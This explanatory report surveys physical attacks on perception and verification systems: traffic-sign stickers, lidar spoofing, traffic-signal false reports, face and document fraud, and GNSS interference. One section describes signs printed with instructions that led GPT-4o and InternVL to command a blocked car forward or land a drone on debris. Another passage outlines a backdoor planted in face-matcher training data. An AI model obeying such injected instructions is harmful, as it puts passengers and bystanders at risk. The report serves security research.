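In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Carmakers keep their sign-recognition software secret, so Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using two openly available networks and tested whether they also fooled the cars.

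Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five pairings of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tried three attacks and two networks on each pairing, testing each of the 30 combinations in three drives. Twenty-eight combinations never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

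One car was therefore more vulnerable than the laboratory results had suggested. The method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had fooled unfamiliar networks only 19 per cent of the time, hid the stop sign from this car in all three runs of one combination. Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, since an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent. The overall pattern of 84 failures in 90 runs is more reliable. All the runs took place in sunshine at about 5 mph, which gave the cameras plenty of time to detect the sign.

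### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

Wang and colleagues found that the software in three of four cars stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, which may explain part of the gap between laboratory networks and production cars. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

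An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool the detector every time it could recognise the sign, but a single success is enough to make the car register a fake one. If the attack works with probability p at each of n independent detection attempts, the chance of hiding a real sign is pⁿ, and the chance of planting a fake one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows both chances for ten attempts.

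| Success rate at each look | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of planting a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | almost 0 | 65 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

In practice, the camera's successive looks are correlated, because a sticker that fools it at 30 metres will probably also fool it at 29. This makes the contrast less extreme, but it is still large. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for the memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90 per cent, roughly, to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

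However, the memory cannot explain the whole gap, because the only car without it resisted all six sticker designs and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests in which two production cars each drove past computer-designed fake signs ten times per scenario. In 97 per cent of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. An attacker could also put up an ordinary counterfeit sign, which might fool human drivers too, so a computer-designed sign matters mainly if people would not mistake it for a real one.

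Both studies of production cars measured success by what the display showed. A driver who sees the real stop sign can still stop, even if the display is wrong. The danger is greater if the car adjusts its speed automatically or the driver relies on the display. Neither study measured how often a misread sign led to a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Adding and removing lidar points

A lidar fires short laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after a time t, the object is at a distance

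d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by 2 allows for the journey out and back. A reflection from 30 metres away takes about 200 billionths of a second. By repeating this in many directions, the sensor builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of individual points.

The receiver records any sufficiently strong pulse of the right colour, including one from an attacker's laser. A fake pulse that arrives 100 billionths of a second after the sensor fires looks like an object 15 metres away. An attacker who knows exactly when the sensor will fire can arrange such points into the shape of a car. Without that timing, the attacker can still flood the receiver with pulses, which scatters the real points to random distances until no object is recognisable.

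Early lidar spoofing attacks could add only a few false points to the sensor's data. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), a 2019 study found that machine-learned object detection made such spoofing difficult, because crude fake points did not look enough like a vehicle. The researchers then designed patterns of points to exploit weaknesses in the detector itself and reported a 75 per cent success rate.

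Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) showed in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that attackers with better equipment do not need to exploit the detector. They could inject more than 6,000 points into one older sensor, while a nearby car produces about 2,000. A fake car made of that many points resembles a real measurement, so it would deceive rule-based software too.

Previous studies had relied almost entirely on that one sensor model. Sato and colleagues tried to inject points into seven models, and only on the model used in those earlier studies could they place points in a shape they chose. Newer sensors vary the interval between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come. A prediction that is wrong by 200 billionths of a second puts the false point 30 metres from its intended place. The largest possible error ranged from about 5 metres on one sensor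 to 191 metres on another.

Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting. They send two pulses with a particular gap for each measurement and reject reflections without that gap. Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to prevent interference between lidars on neighbouring cars, and protection against attackers is a side effect. Sato and colleagues fed their measurements of each feature into models of several object detectors. Without random timing, attempts to insert a fake car succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time on average. With it, the average fell to at most 34 per cent for most detectors. The fingerprinting they observed reduced success by only about 3 percentage points, because roughly 100 false points still got through, which was usually enough to fake a car. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

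These features of newer sensors make it much harder for an attacker to create a fake obstacle of a chosen shape, but they protect less well against attacks that hide real ones. Flooding does not depend on predicting the timing, and Sato and colleagues found that it could remove more than 5,000 points, enough to hide five cars.

### Tests on moving vehicles

Hitting a lidar on a moving car requires accurate aim, and until recently most experiments used sensors that were stationary or moving at walking speed. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracked a car from 110 metres away on a private road. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h while software checked whether a pedestrian standing beside the lane was visible in the lidar data.

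With one newer sensor, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs roughly that distance to brake, and half a second of reaction time would add more than 8 metres. A driving system that first detected a pedestrian in its lane at 20 metres would therefore probably hit them. This is an inference from the detection results, because the software was not driving the car.

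An adapted attack on a sensor with fingerprinting hid the pedestrian every time at distances of more than 40 metres when the car was travelling at 60 km/h. Between 20 and 30 metres the success rate fell to 50 per cent, but the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack. The attack therefore had no clear effect at that range, where the detector was already unreliable.

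In a separate experiment, Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and hit it at no more than 5 km/h. When they instead injected a ghost wall as the vehicle travelled at up to 15 km/h, it stopped and stayed still while the attack continued.

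This is much stronger evidence than a detection rate, because the false data passed through the whole system and caused a collision. However, the vehicle did not use a learned lidar detector. Autoware grouped nearby points into objects by a fixed geometric procedure, so the crash shows how false sensor data can mislead explicit rules. The vehicle was a slow development platform with an older lidar, and commercial robotaxis may have further protection. Sato and colleagues informed manufacturers of the problem before publication.

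The equipment was expensive, and it relied on a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) likewise describes aiming and keeping constant contact with the sensor as the main practical obstacles to external spoofing. It examines malware that is hidden inside the lidar and can be activated by a remote signal. To plant it, an attacker would need access to the sensor beforehand, for example through a supplier.

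Combining lidar with cameras and radar should also help, because an attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor consistently. Sato and colleagues doubt this is enough, since driverless vehicles rely heavily on lidar and researchers have attacked the other sensors too. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the point cloud that flooding produces as almost random noise, with too little information to recover the scene. Such obvious traces make the attack easier for software to detect than to reverse.

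A driving system also uses lidar to work out where it is, by comparing the current point cloud with earlier ones or a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this process over a long route, using a robot. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets and interiors, where earlier versions often failed because walls and corners gave the software many reliable reference points. It also reports that the software could detect the attack by checking the position estimated from lidar against motion sensors inside the vehicle. Those sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so a laser cannot falsify them in the same way.

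### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental cars and drones choose their next action using a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes pictures as input. An attacker can carry out a physical form of prompt injection against them by writing an instruction on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

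Researchers placed a small robot car behind another that blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. They then photographed the scene through the first car's camera in different positions and light. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly produced a command to proceed about 4 per cent of the time. This rose to 88 per cent with a sign bearing a printed instruction on the blocking car, and to 92.5 per cent with one at the side. InternVL's rate rose from 17 per cent to 54 and 42 per cent respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe.

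Whether a sign misleads a model can depend on its wording and colours. In one street scene, GPT-4o correctly chose to stop despite two plainly worded signs, but changed its answer when Burbano and colleagues altered the colours of one of them. They used a search program to find effective combinations of wording and appearance. In simulated images of a drone choosing a rooftop, unsuitable wording in carefully chosen colours misled GPT-4o 6 per cent of the time. Better wording misled it 26 per cent of the time in plain colours and 73 per cent of the time in carefully chosen ones.

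The attacker did not need the model's parameters, but could submit many trial images and knew the developer's instructions to the model. An outsider without that information might do worse. The attack could often succeed without knowledge of the exact camera view. Signs tuned to individual rooftop images worked 84 per cent of the time on those images but only 48 per cent on new ones, while signs designed for a range of images still worked 71 per cent of the time.

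For the robot car, these percentages count commands from the model, not collisions. Burbano and colleagues did test the outcome in a flight simulator, where a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until they added a sign to the debris-covered one. With the sign, it landed among the debris in 92 per cent of the runs. A commercial aircraft might have a separate system that could reject the landing site, but the simulated drone did not.

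Burbano and colleagues suggest that signs transferred better to new scenes with GPT-4o because it recognises text better. If so, a more capable model could be easier to attack, unless its developers also train it to ignore such instructions. Both models date from 2024, and the percentages may be higher or lower for current ones.

Removing text from the images would block the attack, but a car would also miss a construction worker's handwritten detour sign. The model has to identify which instructions are appropriate, and people in the street do not carry credentials that a camera can check.

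### False reports to a traffic signal

The best-studied attack on traffic signals targets a program with no learned part, which makes it a useful comparison. In I-SIG, a connected-vehicle system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, cars broadcast their position and speed by radio. A computer at the junction estimates when each car will arrive and calculates the sequence of green lights that minimises total delay. In road trials in Arizona and California, I-SIG cut delay by 26.6 per cent.

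In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues ran the I-SIG software with simulated traffic. Their attacker controls the radio unit of one car near the junction and reports a false position and speed. Because the unit is genuine, every message carries a valid digital signature, which proves who sent it but not that its contents are true.

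One false report increased total delay by up to 68.1 per cent. I-SIG normally cuts delay by about 27 per cent, so at worst the attack made delay about 23 per cent longer than at a junction without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). The effect of a single report was surprising because the program normally balances the demands of more than 100 cars.

The cause was a design compromise. Junction computers are too slow to plan far ahead, so the program considered only two stages of the signal cycle. It first chose the plans that left the fewest cars unserved, then picked the one with the least delay. A false report that a car would arrive late therefore made the program keep a light green for it, even if dozens of real cars had to wait on other roads.

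Chen and colleagues then used the map of a real junction and an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted there. The attacker sent false reports throughout the hour, choosing those that suited each setting. The table shows the average increase in total delay.

| Share of cars with the radio unit | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 67 per cent | 5 per cent |
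| 75 per cent | 62 per cent | 182 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 64 per cent | 193 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 46 per cent | 133 per cent |

A faster computer that plans five stages ahead almost eliminates the problem if every car has the radio unit, but the government estimated that it could take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of cars to have one. When some cars lack the unit, the program estimates their positions from the other cars' reports, and an attacker can make it infer a long queue that does not exist. Planning further ahead also lets the program postpone serving real cars, so the same cars can lose their turn repeatedly. In one simulation, queues in the left-turn lanes eventually blocked the other lanes, and 22 per cent of the cars needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

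The attacker in this study could run a copy of the I-SIG software to test false reports before sending them. Keeping the software secret might not prevent such attacks. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who does not know the control logic and trains a surrogate model to imitate it. An attacker can therefore use a learned model even when the target is rule-based.

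In these simulations, the attacker could waste green time, but the junction did not fail dangerously because crossing traffic could not be given a green light at the same time. The signal hardware enforces a minimum and maximum green time whatever the program outputs, and a conventional US signal cabinet also monitors for conflicting greens. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the radio reports against the vehicle detectors that many cities already have buried in the road.

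### Crashes and wider disruption

The attacks differ in how many people they affect. A lidar spoofer has to follow one vehicle and mainly endangers its passengers and people nearby. An altered sign stays in place and could affect every passing car that runs the targeted software, though it may not fool other models. False reports to a traffic signal are unlikely to cause a crash directly, but they delay everyone at the junction, including drivers whose cars have no computer to fool.

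An attacker can cause disruption just by making a car stop. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) suggests that an attacker could inject a fake obstacle in front of a driverless car waiting at traffic lights and hold up the traffic behind it. The ghost-wall test by Sato and colleagues confirms that a vehicle can stay still for as long as such an attack lasts. A car that pulls over when it detects someone flooding its lidar avoids a possible collision but may also block a lane. If many cars in a fleet did this at once, they could disrupt a city, as robotaxi stoppages with other causes have done.

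None of these experiments tested an attack on a whole road network. *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) warns that false reports at one I-SIG junction could set off a chain of failures at others. Chen and colleagues calculate that a ten-minute trip through a series of junctions could take some drivers more than two hours, but they assume that every junction on the route is as congested as the single one they simulated.

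## Laboratory tests of face and document checks in digital identity

An attacker trying to fool a remote identity check starts with a phone and the service's app, like any customer. A laboratory can recreate this by giving a tester a phone, the app and a mask, which makes these experiments more realistic than most grid simulations. US government laboratories have run them on dozens of commercial products.

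### From a photographed licence to an account

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps for proving who someone is. It is the part of SP 800-63-4 that covers this process. SP 800-63-4 is a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards.

The applicant photographs a document such as a driving licence. A machine-learning model checks the image for signs of forgery, and a fixed rule compares the barcode with the printed text. The service then looks up the name, date of birth and licence number in a register, such as the state licensing department's, and checks that the person is not listed as dead. The face match and liveness check follow.

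If the applicant passes every check, the service opens an account and ties it to a credential, such as a secret key on the applicant's phone. It also sends a notice to a postal address or phone number that it has validated, so that a victim of impersonation can object. The customer then logs in with the credential. The service may never check the document again, so a mistake at enrolment can last as long as the account.

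Which check matters most depends on what the attacker has. Someone with a stolen but genuine licence has to get past the face matcher and the liveness check. Someone with a forged licence that combines their own portrait with a real person's details would pass both, and the register would confirm the details. Only the document check could detect this fraud, unless the service also obtains the portrait that the licensing department holds.

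### How the attacks work

Passive liveness checks search an ordinary selfie for signs of a presentation attack, such as the texture of paper or the glare of a screen. Active checks require the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

The video used in a video injection attack is often a deepfake, meaning that AI has generated or altered it. It is never shown to the camera, so it has no glare or paper texture. In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs said that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, as fraudsters did with a tax service in Shanghai.

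The service has trouble detecting this because it receives only the data sent by a phone that the applicant controls. It can look for signs of a simulated camera or a modified phone, or require cryptographic proof of authenticity from the phone's hardware. Temoshok and colleagues consider every kind of remote check, including a live video call with staff, vulnerable to some degree.

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that both can use one document. Face matchers are vulnerable to morphs because they have to tolerate changes in the same person's appearance. For example, a matcher might accept two pictures when the distance between their lists of numbers is below 0.7. Two accomplices who are 1.2 apart could not use each other's passports, but a morph halfway between them would be 0.6 from each and match both. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would stop this morph, but it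 would also reject any honest traveller whose haircut and ten years of ageing put them 0.55 from their own photograph. Real morphs rarely fall exactly halfway, but the same trade-off applies.

Face models can also carry backdoors. Training teaches a matcher to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person. An attacker who can alter the training data might add pictures of many people wearing the same unusual glasses and label them all as one person. The matcher could then learn to identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person. The government trials would almost certainly miss such a backdoor because they measure accuracy on ordinary faces and known kinds of fake.

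### Liveness checks against masks, prints and screens

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran the broadest test, described in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. They tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on stored images that the developers had not seen. The images showed about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine attempts, according to an extract of the report reproduced by GuruFocus. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, screen replays and flexible silicone masks well. Every algorithm had high error rates on other types of attack.

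All nine types were already publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. The test used archived images, so it excluded active checks, special lighting and depth cameras. It also did not cover injection.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products with volunteers and phones at a laboratory in Maryland and withholds the vendors' names. In its 2024 trial, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2 per cent, but one product missed 88 per cent of them, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

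The results were worse in the department's next programme, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems caught enough attacks to meet the department's threshold, but only one of twelve passive systems did. Eight of the twelve passive systems rejected acceptably few genuine users. The best passive system missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users. The two trials cannot show whether products are getting worse, because harder attacks could equally explain the difference.

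### Honest users in the dark

A liveness check that rejects many honest customers puts pressure on its owner to loosen it. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such rejections might happen. In the DHS-funded study, 634 volunteers took selfies on three phones, and nine commercial passive systems judged the pictures. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1 per cent of genuine users. The researchers used no attacks, so every rejection was a mistake.

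In office light, with staff helping, seven of the nine systems kept false rejections below 3 per cent on all three phones. Four systems met that threshold when an app took the picture without staff, and only one did in near darkness. One system that made almost no mistakes in office light rejected 66 per cent of genuine users in the dark on an iPhone 14, but 4 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results. It predicts that a typical system would reject 1.4 per cent of genuine users in office light, 2.8 per cent with the app and 5.4 per cent in near darkness. The lamps in the app test also gave a warmer light from a different angle, so the absence of staff may not fully explain the higher rejection rate with the app.

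They warn that loosening the checks in a fragile system to help users in poor light also makes it worse at catching attacks in good light. An attacker can choose the lighting and the phone, while most honest users have one phone and apply when they need to, whatever the light.

### Face matching and forged documents

The rally's face matchers did better than its liveness checks. Ten of 16 met all the department's thresholds for comparing a selfie with a document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, but three systems rejected genuine users more than half the time. Some products failed before comparing any faces because they did not crop the portrait from the document image.

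For the median system, impostors from the same demographic group as the victim caused 11 times as many false matches as random strangers did. At that ratio, a system that accepts 1 in 10,000 random strangers would accept about 1 in 900 same-group impostors. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates against these impostors. The same-group rate is the better guide to fraud, because a thief is unlikely to pick a victim of another sex or generation.

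Document checks performed worst. The department tested seven systems, using forgeries from its own investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system met the thresholds for both. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 per cent, accepted 13.8 per cent of forgeries.

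Another system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine licences and accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries, so a forgery was more likely to pass than a genuine licence. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) states that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells document checks and so has an interest in such comparisons, but the published error rates are consistent with generally poor performance across the systems.

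These results matter most when an impostor puts their own face on a forged licence, because a better face matcher will not stop them.

### Fakes unlike the training data

Morph detection provides the clearest evidence of how well detectors work on new kinds of fake. Ngan and Grother (2025) describe two types of morph detector in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. A single-image detector examines one photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate.

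Single-image detectors work well on morphs made with software that was also used to make some of their training examples. Ngan and Grother report that accuracy on unfamiliar types of morph "is often very poor". Printing and scanning a morph can also remove visible traces of morphing. Differential detectors perform more consistently because they usually build on face recognition, so they compare identities instead of looking for flaws left by a particular program.

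In 2026, Ngan reported that a leading differential detector would catch about 72 per cent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 in 100 genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Staff would have to investigate 10,000 false alarms for every million genuine photographs. She suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's ongoing comparison of detectors, *FATE MORPH*, uses a stricter limit of 3 false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs, at which any detector catches fewer morphs.

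Ngan's update also shows that over seven years face matchers have become much better at recognising the right person but hardly any better at rejecting morphs. This fits the distance example, since a morph resembles both people. Ngan expects that the morph problem may largely disappear if developers learn to make matchers tell twins apart.

Deepfake video detectors can fail in the same way if they learn the traces of particular generators. A detector could score very well on last year's fakes, but a service would learn little from that score about how well it will detect next year's. NIST tries to limit this problem in its morph tests by adding new morphing methods as they appear, including two recent ones that use diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators.

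### Ten million checks a year

Even an accurate detector turns away many honest people when attacks are rare. Suppose a service runs 10 million checks a year, and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, giving 10,000 attacks and 9,990,000 honest attempts. A detector that misses 5 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest attempts would let through 500 attacks and reject 99,900 honest attempts.

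The detector flags 109,400 people in all, of whom 9,500 are attackers. In general, if p is the share of checks that are attacks, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who are attackers is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

which comes to 8.7 per cent here. More than nine in ten of the people flagged are honest.

The table applies the same arithmetic to error rates from the 2025 rally. The attack rate is still an assumption, and real attackers may use fakes that the laboratory did not test.

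| Detector | Attacks missed | Honest users rejected | Attacks let through | Honest users turned away | Attackers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 5% | 1% | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Best passive system | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 170 | under 50,000 | over 16% |
| Active system that met every threshold | 3.3% | 4.8% | 330 | about 480,000 | 2.0% |
| Active system that missed no attacks | 0% | about 6% | 0 | about 600,000 | 1.6% |

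Each year, the active system that missed nothing would stop 500 more attacks than the illustrative detector but turn away 500,000 more honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an impostor could take, so a pension fund and a discussion forum would reasonably choose differently.

Having staff review flagged cases reduces the harm to honest users but costs money. At ten minutes each, 109,400 reviews would take about 18,000 hours a year. Reviewers who find that more than nine in ten flagged users are honest may also start approving cases by habit.

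Repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but a service still needs to limit retries and watch for repeated use of the same device.

### What the standards require

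Temoshok and colleagues set numerical limits for most steps in the chain. A face matcher may accept at most 1 impostor in 10,000 and reject at most 1 genuine user in 100, and its error rates for any demographic group may be at most 25 per cent higher than for the whole population. Fewer than 7 per cent of presentation attacks may succeed. Automated document checks may accept up to 10 per cent of forgeries and reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents, which is generous because some impostors face no other check. The guidelines require periodic independent testing of face-matching and liveness algorithms but only recommend it for document checks.

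The rules on injection and deepfakes have no pass mark, so a service with a poor detector could still comply. A service must try to confirm that its pictures come from a real camera, and it must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. It must also test its analysis software on available fakes and genuine media, record how many fakes the software missed, and give that figure on request to organisations that rely on the service. For live video calls, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

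The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has a more specific test for injection, set out in its technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024). Before it appeared, buyers had no common basis for comparing vendors' defences, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. CEN approved the specification for a provisional three years. After two years, CEN's members comment on whether it should become a full European Standard. A separate proposal for an international standard is under way at ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies.

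The European specification has three levels, according to Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks. At the basic level, a vendor only has to state that it meets the minimum technical requirements. At the substantial level, a laboratory must try at least 10 different fakes and two ways of injecting them. At the high level, it must try at least 15 fakes and three ways of injecting them. The laboratory must also measure how many honest users the system rejects, so a vendor cannot pass by blocking almost everyone.

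These minimums are small. If a laboratory tried each of 15 fakes once by each of three methods and the system blocked all 45 attempts, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Vendors can choose longer tests. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing, with 1.3 per cent false rejections. This is encouraging for one product, but the company published the figures to promote that product, and the results cover only the attacks the laboratory tried.

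### Chips, signed credentials and counters

Reading a passport's chip replaces the document check, the weakest learned model in the verification process, with a check of a digital signature that nobody can forge without the issuing state's secret key. The result of the signature check does not depend on lighting or a threshold.

The signature proves that nobody has changed the data since the state issued the passport, but a remote service still needs a face match and a liveness check to confirm that the person holding the phone is the person in the photograph. The signature also does not protect against a morph submitted with the passport application, because the state would sign the blended photograph like any other and issue a genuine passport that two people can use. Ngan and Grother advise authorities to take the photographs under trusted conditions, which greatly reduces this risk.

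A signed credential, such as a digital driving licence on a phone, can remove the need for image analysis at each new service. But someone has to check the holder's identity before issuing it, and a mistake in that check affects every service that accepts the credential. A thief may also take over the phone or the account used to recover it. Signatures also depend on cryptography, and AI models have recently found weaknesses in some of it.

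An in-person check lets the organisation control the camera and the room, so an applicant has little chance to inject a video. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require such a check, with a trained agent, at their highest assurance level. Agents can still mistake one person for another or take bribes, and the guidelines also require controls against staff collusion.

| Method | What still depends on a model or a person | Main weakness | Who may struggle to use it |
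|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed document and selfie | Document check, face match and liveness check | Forgeries, masks and injected video | People with poor lighting or unsuitable phones |
| Passport chip and selfie | Face match and liveness check | Morphs in genuine passports, injected video | People without a chipped passport or a phone that can read it |
| Signed credential on a phone | The check made before issue | Stolen phones, weak account recovery, mistakes at issue | People without a recent phone or the documents to enrol |
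| In-person check | The agent's judgement | Look-alikes, good forgeries, corrupt staff | People who live far away, cannot travel or cannot take time off |

Active liveness checks may also exclude some people. According to Paravision, which supplied the best passive system in the rally, DHS found that some active checks had higher error rates among older users.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services offer a trusted referee, someone trained to decide unusual cases. They list people who may need one, including those who are disabled, homeless, displaced by a disaster, without a bank account or unable to obtain the usual documents. The referee may accept other evidence, or a statement from someone who knows the applicant.

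An impostor can also ask for a referee, and may tell a convincing story about a lost passport. The guidelines therefore require all the routes a service offers to give comparable assurance. If a service adds chip reading but still accepts photographed licences from everyone else, a forger will submit a photographed licence.

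## Measurements from systems in service

Laboratory tests measure how a system responds to attacks that researchers choose. Counts of problems in everyday use, kept by operators and regulators, give a better idea of how often problems occur and how well people handle them. These counts depend heavily on who reports and what equipment can record. Aviation has unusually good records of interference with satellite navigation, but this interference targets radio receivers rather than learned models.

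### How a receiver loses or mistakes its position

A receiver for GPS, or for its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts, works out where it is from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. In simplified form, each satellite i gives one equation:

rᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + cb

Here rᵢ is the apparent distance to the satellite, sᵢ is the satellite's known position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the apparent distance by 300 metres.

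Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jamming overwhelms them with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. In spoofing, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals timed to match a false position. Many receivers use more satellites than they need for a position and check that the measured distances to them agree, which can expose one faulty satellite. But if the attacker calculates every distance from the same false position, the distances agree and the check passes. False data injection defeats a grid's residual test in the same way.

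If the attacker delays every signal equally, only the clock term b changes. The computed position stays correct but the clock is wrong, which is a problem for substation equipment that gets its time from satellites.

### Signal losses on airline flights

The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses data recorded automatically by the aircraft of more than 300 operators. These aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and 56.1 times in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one loss for every 18 flights. The share of flights affected may be smaller, because one flight can lose the signal several times.

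Crews report far fewer events than aircraft record. In a presentation covering January 2023 to September 2024, IATA (2025) counted 36,253 reports of interference, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Aircraft recorded signal losses roughly 50 to 70 times as often in those years. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many events crews don't report, because the two figures come from different sets of flights and a recorded loss can have a cause other than interference, such as a solar storm.

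| Count | Result | Denominator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal losses recorded by aircraft, 2025 | 57.1 per 1,000 flights | Flights by airlines that share data with IATA | Spoofing that never interrupts the signal |
| Interference reported by crews, January 2023 to September 2024 | 0.77 per 1,000 flights | Flights covered by IATA's reporting programme | Events that crews did not notice or report |
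| Reports required by India's regulator, November 2023 to November 2025 | 1,951 cases | Not given | Events that crews did not recognise |

India's total comes from a minister's answer to parliament, which GPS World reported. Comparing it with IATA's rates would require the number of flights.

The first count is least reliable for spoofing, the more dangerous kind of interference, because a spoofed receiver may still have a strong signal. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in its recorded data. Crew reports suggest that spoofing is growing faster than jamming. Between 2023 and 2025, reported spoofing rose by 193 per cent and reported jamming by 67 per cent (IATA, 2026). Some of the growth in reported spoofing may come from crews who have learned to recognise it.

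Military forces are the largest source of deliberate interference, according to IATA's risk assessment. The best-known hotspots are in conflict zones, but the problem has spread beyond them. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a marked rise in signal losses since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) says that attacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights.

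### How crews coped

Pilots who lose satellite navigation can check their position using ground-based radio beacons and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement without an outside signal. They can also ask air traffic controllers to guide them by radar. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, which Franklin (2026) wrote for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, states that the aircraft remains fully controllable. However, the workload can rise sharply, and crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects all aircraft nearby.

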